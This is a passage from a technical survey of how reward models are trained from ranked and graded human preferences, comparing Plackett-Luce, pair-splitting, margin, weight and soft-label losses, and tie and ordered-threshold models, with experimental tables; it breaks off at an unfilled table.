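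Marking only the best response causes no such error if Plackett-Luce holds. A is best 66.5% of the time and C 9.0%, which gives the correct odds of 7.4 to 1. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives the exact condition under which splitting rankings into pairs is consistent for Plackett-Luce. The method must pair the response at a given position with every response below it, all with the same weight, though the weight may differ between positions. Keeping only the best and worst response of each ranking breaks this condition. The odds for A over C among the pairs kept are then 20 to 1, which implies a gap of 3 instead of the correct 2.

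### What splitting costs

Zhu and colleagues analyzed both methods for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that both converge to the true rewards, with errors that shrink as one over the square root of the number of rankings. The full likelihood is more precise in large samples. It also had the smaller error in a simulation with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and its advantage was larger with nine responses.

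Their formulas also show how large the difference is. For the simplest case, in which all the responses have equal rewards, the table gives the number of independent comparisons that would be as informative as one ranking.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 |

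Splitting therefore needs about 4% more rankings of three responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision. The dependence between pairs matters much more when counting the data. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons. Unless developers correct for this, a ranking of nine adds six times as many terms to the split loss as a ranking of four, although it contains only about three times as much information.

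A second advantage of the full likelihood is that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry to near-certain preferences, as Xu and Kankanhalli proved. Both advantages depend on the model being right, and splitting rankings into pairs relies on it less. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies a fixed set of items that an annotator ranks repeatedly. Its method counts how often each item finishes above each other item. The paper proves that this recovers the true order, apart from items very close in value, for any noise in a broad class that includes the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions. The method requires an upper limit on the variance of the noise but no assumption about its shape within that class. The guarantee covers the order of the items but not the gaps between them. The paper also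 proves that learning from winners alone is harder, because the data contain little information about items that rarely win.

### Do longer rankings help?

Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of the full likelihood gets worse with longer rankings, which they attribute to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that improves as rankings get longer. Their algorithm chooses which responses the annotator ranks, favoring those with the greatest uncertainty. The bound limits how far the policy falls short of the best possible reward. Its main term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for rankings of $K$ responses, so it is half as large for rankings of eight as for pairs.

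This main term is the same for both methods. A secondary term, which matters when data are scarce, grows with the fourth power of $K$ for the full likelihood but doesn't depend on $K$ after splitting. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also found similar guarantees for the two methods when the rankings are complete.

Splitting did slightly better in Lee and colleagues' synthetic tests. After 200 rankings of five responses, the policy fell short of the best possible reward by 0.04 with the full likelihood and by 0.02 with splitting. They attribute the difference to how the algorithm selects responses, because the full-likelihood version must approximate an average over possible rankings. When the algorithm selected responses at random, which requires no such approximation, the shortfalls were 0.08 with the full likelihood and 0.07 with splitting. These results give little reason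 to expect splitting to be more accurate on a dataset developers have already collected, but it did no worse than the full likelihood in these tests.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, warn that the benefit of longer rankings "might be an artifact of the PL model". They point out that under Plackett-Luce, pairs with no response in common are independent, so a ranking of ten responses contains five independent comparisons. If the ten are five copies of A and five copies of B, the model predicts five independent judgments of A against B, but a real annotator ranking them in one sitting would give the same judgment five times. The same caution applies to the figure of 12 comparisons for a ranking of nine, and to experiments that generate their rankings from Plackett-Luce.

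### An experiment with machine-made rankings

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested both methods by training a simulated robot arm on three tasks from Meta-World, a robotics benchmark. After a warm-up period, each of 182 training rounds added one attempt at the task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, then ranked four sets of three, four or five frames, drawn at random from past attempts, by how close the task was to completion. The researchers trained one reward model with the full likelihood and another by splitting the rankings, using the same number of queries for both. A third learned from four single pairs per round.

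Each condition was run with five random seeds, which determine the chance events in training, and each final policy was tested on 20 episodes. The table gives average success rates in percent, including those for an "oracle" baseline that didn't depend on the AI's preferences.

| Method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood, 3 frames | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Full likelihood, 4 frames | 86 | 48 | 41 |
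| Full likelihood, 5 frames | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Splitting, 3 frames | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Splitting, 4 frames | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Splitting, 5 frames | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Oracle | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Splitting the rankings did better in six of the nine matched comparisons, and the full likelihood did better in three. Averaged over all tasks and ranking lengths, splitting had a success rate of 54% and the full likelihood 52%. The largest difference was in pressing the button with five frames, where the full likelihood succeeded 26% of the time and splitting 7%. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.045, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance 4.5% of the time if the methods were equally good. But this was the smallest of nine p-values, and correcting for the number of tests raised it to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues cautiously suggest that keeping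 longer rankings whole can help, but the corrected result doesn't support this.

The experiment also doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because results varied widely between seeds. With splitting and five frames, the robot closed the door in 0%, 10%, 25%, 100% and 100% of episodes, depending on the seed. In that condition, the two methods' average success rates would have had to differ by about 85 percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.05.

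Longer rankings were not clearly better than single pairs either. Four rankings of five frames contain 40 pairs, ten times as many as the single-pair method received, yet single pairs averaged 55% across the three tasks. This is consistent with long rankings containing less independent information than the model implies, but five seeds are too few to establish it.

The choice of frames may matter more. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three frames per round, random frames led to 27% success over three seeds, while frames that showed different stages of the task led to 93%.

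## Margins, weights and soft labels for degrees of preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" as the same win. Developers who want to use the difference usually keep the loss and add a number that depends on the grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Developers can subtract a margin from the reward gap, multiply the loss by a weight, or replace the win with a soft label, a target probability below 1. The table gives typical settings. The weights come from a dataset with only three grades.

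| Grade | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 |

In the formulas below, $\Delta$ is the reward gap $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$.

### A margin on the reward gap

Meta used a margin for Llama 2, a family of language models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and graded their choice on the four levels in the table. The loss was

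$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m),$$

where $m$ is the margin for the grade. The margin works like a handicap. For a "significantly better" pair, a gap of 3 counts as a gap of 0, so the loss still pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.5. Without the margin, the force at that gap would be 0.05. At a gap of 6 the force is 0.05 with the margin and 0.002 without it. It never reaches zero, so the margin is neither a target nor a ceiling. It only postpones the point at which the force fades.

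Wins by the worse response can still stop the reward gap from growing, but only after it has passed its true value. Suppose 73.1% of annotators call A slightly better than B and the rest call B slightly better. The true gap is 1, but the margin loss is lowest at a gap of 1.65. If both groups said "significantly better" instead, with the same split, the loss would be lowest at 3.54.

The margin loss also doesn't correspond to any probability of the annotator's answer. There are eight possible answers, four grades in each direction, and their probabilities should add up to 1. The eight values of $\sigma(\pm\Delta - m)$ add up to 1.87 at a gap of 0 and 2.07 at a gap of 1. Afsharrad and colleagues object more broadly that none of the three losses comes with a model of how annotators choose a grade, and that developers have to set the numbers by hand.

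Meta tested two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
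| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The improvement was about half a percentage point overall and 1.6 points at most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, so the test set had at most 14,000. Each overall figure therefore has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are somewhat more certain, because all three were tested on the same comparisons.

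The margin had a clearer effect on the scores themselves, which split into a high group and a low group. Larger margins made the split more pronounced. One would expect this from a loss that keeps widening the gaps between scores. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew. Annotators still graded their choices on four levels, but Meta trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the closer ones.

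Discarding close pairs makes the fitted scale less accurate, even with the ordinary loss. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, annotators perceive it with logistic noise, and developers discard every answer with a perceived difference smaller than 1 in either direction. A is ahead by more than 1 in 50% of answers, and B is in 11.9%. The odds among the remaining answers are 4.2 to 1, which gives a fitted gap of 1.43. Likewise, a true gap of 2 becomes 2.74. The filter keeps the order but inflates the gaps, because it removes many of the answers that favor the weaker option, and the scale depends on how often those occur.

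### A weight on the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -w \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

They point out that this amounts to showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The names given to these losses are not always accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a scheme from the INF-ORM reward model, with values of 10, 3 and 1, and calls the value a margin although it multiplies the loss.

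If all the answers about a pair have the same grade, the weight scales both sides equally and the best-fitting gap doesn't change. If the two sides use different grades, the weights distort the gap. Suppose 60% of annotators find A much better than B and 40% find it slightly worse, with weights of 3 for "much" and 1 for "slightly". The weighted totals are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for B, so the fitted probability that A wins is 1.8/2.2 = 0.82 instead of 0.60, and the fitted gap is 1.50 instead of 0.41. With weights of 10 and 1, the probability would be 0.94.

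Weights can reverse a majority preference. If 40% of annotators find A much better, 60% find it slightly worse, and "much" gets three times the weight of "slightly", the fitted probability for A is 0.67. Some developers may want this, since a strong preference held by a large minority arguably should count for more than a weak one held by a small majority. But then the reward no longer predicts how often annotators choose A. The grades are also ordinal, so the answers don't show whether one "much better" equals two, three or ten "slightly better".

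### A soft label as the target

The soft-label loss gives part of the credit to each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the label $p$. The best-fitting gap is therefore the log-odds of $p$. For the labels 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, the best-fitting gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the model's gap is larger than the best-fitting one, minimizing the loss reduces it.

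The three losses differ most on pairs for which every annotator gives the same answer. Suppose everyone calls A significantly better, and training can move the two scores freely. The last column of the table gives the gap between the scores under each loss after the number of small steps that the ordinary loss needs to reach a gap of 5.

| Loss | Best-fitting gap | Gap after the same number of steps |
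|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | None | 5.0 |
| Margin of 3 | None | 8.0 |
| Weight of 3 | None | 6.1 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.9 |

Only the soft label makes the result independent of when training stops, but choosing the labels also fixes the gaps between rewards. Two "slightly better" steps add up to a gap of 2.20, which is more than the 1.73 for "better". So if annotators find A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A better than C, no set of three rewards matches all three labels, even though the answers are sensible.

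### What developers found

Apple introduced its soft-label loss in 2024. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes the same four grades of preference as Llama 2 and reports that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin, but gives no figures. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that their weighted loss worked better than the margin in their own tests. Meta, Apple and Nvidia each reported a gain from the loss they had introduced.

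Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Skywork-Reward*. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss consistently did better than several losses meant to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses. But another reward model had labelled about 73% of their 82,000 training pairs, so this is weak evidence about grades from people.

More recent lab reports haven't settled the matter. Apple's 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, mentions a preference loss similar to the one in Apple's 2024 report. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an Nvidia reward model trained with the ordinary loss, without a margin or weight, although Nvidia researchers had proposed the weighted loss a year earlier. Neither report compares the three alternatives. Afsharrad and colleagues do, but mainly as baselines for a method that learns the boundaries between grades from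 the data.

Most published figures measure accuracy, or how often the reward model picks the right response. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the losses differ mainly in the gaps they produce between scores. A developer who uses the reward model to select responses can reasonably start with the ordinary loss. For policy training, soft labels keep the gaps finite, which is a better reason to prefer them than any accuracy figure so far.

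### When soft labels are unbiased

A soft label needs a meaning if its value is to be more than a guess. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, supply one. They treat each annotator as a random draw from the whole population of people who use the language. Their one assumption is that the mean label for a pair equals the share of that population who prefer the first response:

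$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = P(A \succ B),$$

where $Z$ is the label a randomly drawn annotator gives. With only wins and losses, this is the usual assumption behind training on comparisons. If 80% of people prefer A, then 80% of annotators give a 1 and the rest give a 0, and the mean is 0.8.

Labels on a finer scale can have the same mean as binary labels. Suppose annotators may also answer "the same", which counts as 0.5. If 60% of them give a 1 and 40% give a 0.5, the mean is again 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Mixing two available labels in the right proportions can produce any mean between them. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that every unbiased way of labeling is a mixture of such two-label schemes.

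The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the label's mean, and all unbiased scales lead to the same reward model given unlimited data. The finer scale helps when data is limited, because its labels vary less. For a share of 0.8, wins and losses have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The mixture of 1 and 0.5 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so three of these labels estimate the share as precisely as eight wins and losses. If the scale included 0.8 and everyone chose it, the variance would be zero.

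The paper formalizes this with a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. For any unbiased graded scale, this complexity is no greater than it is for wins and losses, so the bound on overfitting is equal or tighter. A tighter bound makes better results plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

Liu, Pan and colleagues recognize that words such as "slightly better" don't automatically satisfy the assumption. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, and "slightly worse" means 25% would. They compare this with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

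Their experiments test the variance argument with simulated annotators. The researchers took the true probability for each pair from a large reward model and used these probabilities to generate labels with the two-label construction, so the assumption held by design. They then trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), as reward models. The table gives the trained models' accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

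| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| True probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On the same dataset, the differences are within the variation between runs. On RewardBench, they are much larger, and most of the gain comes from adding the middle label. Going from three labels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

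A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties, which were labeled 0.5. With 25% ties, accuracy on the same dataset rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. RewardBench scores followed no consistent pattern as the share rose from 0% to 75%, ranging from 75.5% to 77.5% for Llama and from 82.4% to 84.9% for Gemma. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

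The ties had a far greater effect on the predicted probabilities. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured these with the soft-label loss against the true probabilities. Without ties, Llama got 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, both worse than the 0.69 a model gets by always predicting 50%. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. The reward models trained without ties put more than 90% of pairs in the right order, but they had evidently learned gaps that were much too large.

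### Shares of people or sizes of difference

None of these experiments shows that human grades are unbiased in the required sense. An annotator who says "slightly better" may mean that a small majority would agree, or that the difference is small. For example, if two answers are identical except that one has a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one and call it slightly better. The share who prefer it is then close to 100%, but the mean label is about 0.75.

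The assumption can also fail when annotators disagree. If A and B again have a true gap of 1, 73.1% of people prefer A. If all annotators report their own preference and call it slight, the labels are 0.75 from those who prefer A and 0.25 from those who prefer B. Their mean is 0.62, and the fitted gap is 0.47, less than half the true one. Uncertainty enters the mean twice, through the annotators' disagreement about the winner and through the softening of each answer. If everyone chose the strongest grade, the mean would be 0.71, much closer to the true share. Stronger grades from those who prefer A than from those who prefer B would also raise the mean, and could raise it above the true share.

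Some evidence supports each reading. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more often on pairs with stronger grades, as expected if grades reflect shares. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between grades and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness ratings, as expected if grades reflect sizes. The Bradley-Terry model predicts both findings, since it makes the share rise with the gap. So neither finding shows whether annotators have shares or sizes in mind, or that 0.75 is the right number for "slightly better".

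A single conversion table is also unlikely to suit every kind of question. Llama 2's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of "significantly better" pairs about safety, while its helpfulness model agreed on 80.7% of such pairs about helpfulness. For "slightly better" pairs, the figures were 65.7% and 60.9%. These results give no reason to think that a grade corresponds to the same share of people agreeing in both domains, although they aren't estimates of that share, because the models' own mistakes lower the figures.

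Under the proposed instruction, annotators would estimate a share directly, which would remove the ambiguity. Their task would also be harder, since they would have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Only a trial with human annotators could show whether their errors cancel, as the errors in the guesses about the ox did.

Developers can avoid having to decide what "slightly better" means by collecting several plain choices for each pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the probability that one response is preferred, for instance the average of several votes. If seven of ten annotators choose A, the label is 0.7, but this takes ten judgments for one pair.

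## Ties and degrees of preference as thresholds on the reward gap

Margins, weights and soft labels all require developers to decide in advance how much each grade of preference counts. An ordered-threshold model estimates this from the annotators' answers. It assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap with noise and picks the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. Training fits the cut points between the ranges along with the rewards. Statisticians first applied the idea to ties.

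### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges can't detect differences smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ and call them ties. Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the true gap. With logistic noise, A wins when the perceived gap is above $\alpha$, and B wins when it is below $-\alpha$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha).$$

Whatever probability remains goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, also give the model in its original form, which uses the exponentials of the rewards, $a = e^{r_A}$ and $b = e^{r_B}$, and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$:

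$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{a}{a + \nu b}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,ab}{(a + \nu b)(b + \nu a)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, then $\nu$ is 1, ties have probability 0, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the true gap between A and B is 1, A wins 62.2% of the time, B wins 18.2%, and 19.5% of comparisons are ties.

We can recover the gap $\Delta$ and the threshold $\alpha$ from those percentages. The log-odds of a win for A are 0.5, which equals $\Delta - \alpha$, and the log-odds of a win for B are −1.5, which equals $-\Delta - \alpha$. Solving these equations gives a gap of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Rao-Kupper is an ordered-threshold model with three categories and cut points at $\pm\alpha$.

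Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from Luce's axiom instead. It requires the odds of a win for A against a win for B to stay at $a/b$, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{a}{a + b + 2\kappa\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\kappa\sqrt{ab}}{a + b + 2\kappa\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how common ties are. With $\nu = 3$ and $\kappa = 1$, two equally good responses tie half the time under either model. For A against B, Rao-Kupper then predicts 47.5% wins, 41.5% ties and 10.9% losses, and Davidson predicts 38.7%, 47.0% and 14.3%.

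The choice between the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models matters to developers who discard ties. Under Davidson's model, the odds among the remaining comparisons are 2.72 to 1, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit finds the correct gap of 1. Under Rao-Kupper, the odds are 4.35 to 1 and the fitted gap is 1.47, so discarding ties inflates the gaps in the same way as discarding close pairs.

### Training on ties

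Chen and colleagues built both models into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. Ordinary DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the gap between the rewards of the two responses. In the new versions, training on a win still widens the gap, while training on a tie pushes it toward zero.

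The main experiments used machine translation. For each sentence, the researchers sampled 32 translations and scored them with an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese-to-English translation, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the policy worse at translating. A policy trained with the tie models translated about as well as one trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the starting model. A test on summaries gave the same pattern.

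The table shows how well the implied rewards classified new pairs as clear or tied under the Rao-Kupper rule, with $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the standard deviation of the reward gap on tied pairs.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Spread of gaps on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
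| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A policy trained only on clear pairs implied near-certain preferences between translations that the metric scored almost equally. Adding tied pairs to the training data corrected this even in ordinary DPO, much as ties improved the predicted probabilities in the soft-label experiments. But the researchers, rather than annotators, chose the ties, using the metric score for translations and the reward gap under an earlier DPO model for summaries. They made half of all translation pairs ties.

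### What a forced choice does to the gap

Many datasets offer annotators no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what follows if annotators behave as Rao and Kupper supposed and flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. With unlimited data, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then finds the gap

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-\Delta}}.$$

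The added term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, which makes the fitted gap too small, and the term's size never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$. With a threshold of 0.5, half of the 19.5% ties go to A, which raises its share to 72.0% and gives a fitted gap of 0.94 instead of 1. The gap shrinks much more with $\nu = 5$, the value used in most of the paper's experiments. Equally good responses then tie two-thirds of the time, and a gap of 1 is fitted as 0.58 and a gap of 2 as 1.30. Two fitted gaps of 0.58 add up to only 1.17, not 1.30, so no set of rewards for A, B and C reproduces all three comparisons.

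This result assumes that annotators who would have declared a tie flip a coin when they have to choose. Suppose instead that they still perceive a slight difference and report its direction. A then wins whenever the perceived gap is above zero, which happens 73.1% of the time, and Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Real annotators probably flip a coin in some cases and report a slight difference in others.

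Breaking ties by coin flip also does little harm when ties are rare. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reanalyzes a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs for a semester abroad. About 11% of the answers were "no preference". Splitting these evenly between the two universities, which has the same average effect as coin flips, put London 0.982 above Stockholm on a normal-noise scale, compared with 0.998 under a threshold model. Cattelan cautions that the results can differ more when ties are common.

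Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested their argument on simulated answers with a known reward. The average error in the gaps was only 0.02 to 0.04 larger for Bradley-Terry than for the tie model. They also propose a correction for datasets without ties, which subtracts the added term from the model's gap before computing the loss. This correction appears to work in the wrong direction. The term is negative for a positive gap, so subtracting it enlarges the gap used in the loss, and training settles on a smaller model gap. With $\nu = 5$ and a true gap of 1, the correction as described leads to a gap of 0.33, which is worse than 0.58 without it. The correction did raise the accuracy of a very small DPO model from 53.3% to 60.4%, but recovering the true gaps can't explain that improvement.

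Because they lacked human data with ties, the researchers also used two language models to label whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. One labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and the other 3,553 (about 2%). With $\nu = 5$, even a pair with a reward gap of 3 should tie 19% of the time. That value gave the best test accuracy, but it doesn't match how often the language models labeled pairs as ties.

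### From ties to grades

More cut points turn the tie model into a model of graded comparisons. With $K$ grades in order from "much worse" to "much better", and cut points $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_{K-1}$ between them,

$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or lower}) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta).$$

The probability of each grade is the difference between two neighboring values. The table uses five grades with cut points at ±0.5 and ±1.5.

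| Grade | Perceived gap | True gap 0 | True gap 1 (A and B) | True gap 2 (A and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Above 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.195 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.107 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.047 |
| Much worse | Below −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.076 | 0.029 |

For A and B, "much better" requires a perceived gap above 1.5, which has probability $\sigma(1 - 1.5) = 0.378$. The probability of at least "slightly better" is $\sigma(1 - 0.5) = 0.622$, so the probability of "slightly better" alone is the difference, which is 0.245 when computed from the unrounded values.

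The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator chose. For an inner grade, this loss is lowest when the gap is in the middle of the grade's range. Training on an answer of "slightly better" therefore moves the gap toward 1. At a gap of 3, the loss has a slope of 0.74 with respect to the gap, so training reduces the gap. Only the top and bottom grades have losses that keep falling as the gap grows in their direction.

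Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, shows that under this model the odds of A being better by at least some amount are $e^{2\Delta}$ times the odds of B being better by at least that amount, whatever the amount. For a gap of 1, this factor is 7.39. In the table, the odds are 1.65 for "slightly better" or higher and 0.22 for "slightly worse" or lower. For the outer grades, they are 0.61 and 0.082, and the ratio is 7.39 in both cases. Developers can check this with repeated judgments of one pair. If the two ratios clearly differed, no symmetric set of cut points would fit the judgments.

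Agresti fitted the model to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-grade scale. The cut points were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so a "mild" preference covered a range 0.46 wide and a "moderate" one a range 1.57 wide. Evenly spaced margins such as 1, 2 and 3 would have fitted their answers poorly. In the comparison of the best brand with the worst, the model predicted that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries would strongly prefer the best, and 12 did.

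Davidson's tie model has a similar extension, the adjacent-categories model, which compares each grade only with its neighbors. If the odds that a mild preference favors the better ribbon are 3.4 to 1, the odds are 11.5 to 1 (the square) for a moderate preference and 38.9 to 1 (the cube) for a strong one. Both models fitted the 300 comparisons well, with almost identical measures of misfit.

### Why the margin loss has no ceiling

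Under this model, the term $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ in Llama 2's margin loss is the probability that the perceived gap exceeds the margin $m$. The loss therefore treats an answer of "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", with a cut point the developers fixed in advance.

At a gap of 5 and a cut point of 0.5, the probability of "at least slightly better" is 98.9%, but the probability of exactly "slightly better", which has an upper cut point of 1.5, is 1.8%. The margin loss is therefore low for a "slightly better" label at a gap where the annotator would almost certainly have chosen a higher grade. The two losses agree for the top grade because there is no grade above it.

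The reading also explains why the margin loss's eight values add up to more than 1. "At least slightly better" includes "much better", so the loss counts some perceived gaps several times. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) accordingly call their own margin losses "margin-exceedance surrogates, not normalized ordinal likelihoods". Ties are the simplest example of what margin losses leave out. Chen and colleagues note that DPO with a fixed margin is the same as their Rao-Kupper version without its term for ties, which is the term that shrinks gaps.

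### Fitting the cut points

"A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" describe the same judgment, so the cut points must be symmetric around zero if the order in which the annotator sees the responses doesn't matter. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this. They also try a version with free cut points, reasoning that people may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. But in a comparison, praise for one response is criticism of the other, so free cut points can instead pick up a difference between the first response shown and the second. Agresti suggests handling this order effect with one extra number that shifts every cut point by the same amount.

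A more serious problem is that rewards and cut points can grow together. Suppose the model places every pair's reward gap inside the range for its observed grade. For a pair graded "slightly better", with a gap of 1 and a range of 0.5 to 1.5, the grade has probability 0.245. Doubling all rewards and cut points raises this to 0.462, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.987. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that in this case the loss keeps falling toward zero as the scale grows, so no finite solution minimizes it. The same happens under Bradley-Terry when one response always wins.

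Disagreement between annotators prevents this in principle, but a large network may memorize the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squares of the cut points. The cut points grew throughout training without the penalty, but both they and the rewards settled once it was added. The penalty removes the incentive to stretch the whole scale, though it doesn't strictly limit the gap for pairs in the top grade, which has no upper boundary. The size of the rewards now depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers tuned.

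### Thresholds in trained reward models

The statistical model that Afsharrad and colleagues use is decades older than their 2026 work. Tutz (1986), in *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response*, derived a model for ordered strengths of preference from random utility, with ties as a special case, and Agresti's version has the same logistic curve and symmetric cut points. Afsharrad and colleagues call their method the first principled mathematical framework for using such grades in reward-model training. It adds the training of the cut points together with a neural network, and the penalty that this requires.

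The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral and Zephyr (7 billion each). They used human comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven grades, including a tie. The baselines were the margin, weighted and soft-label losses. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs. "Best baseline" is the highest accuracy among the three baselines for each row and benchmark, and "thresholds" is the version with symmetric cut points.

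| Data and model | RewardBench, best baseline | RewardBench, thresholds | RM-Bench, best baseline | RM-Bench, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
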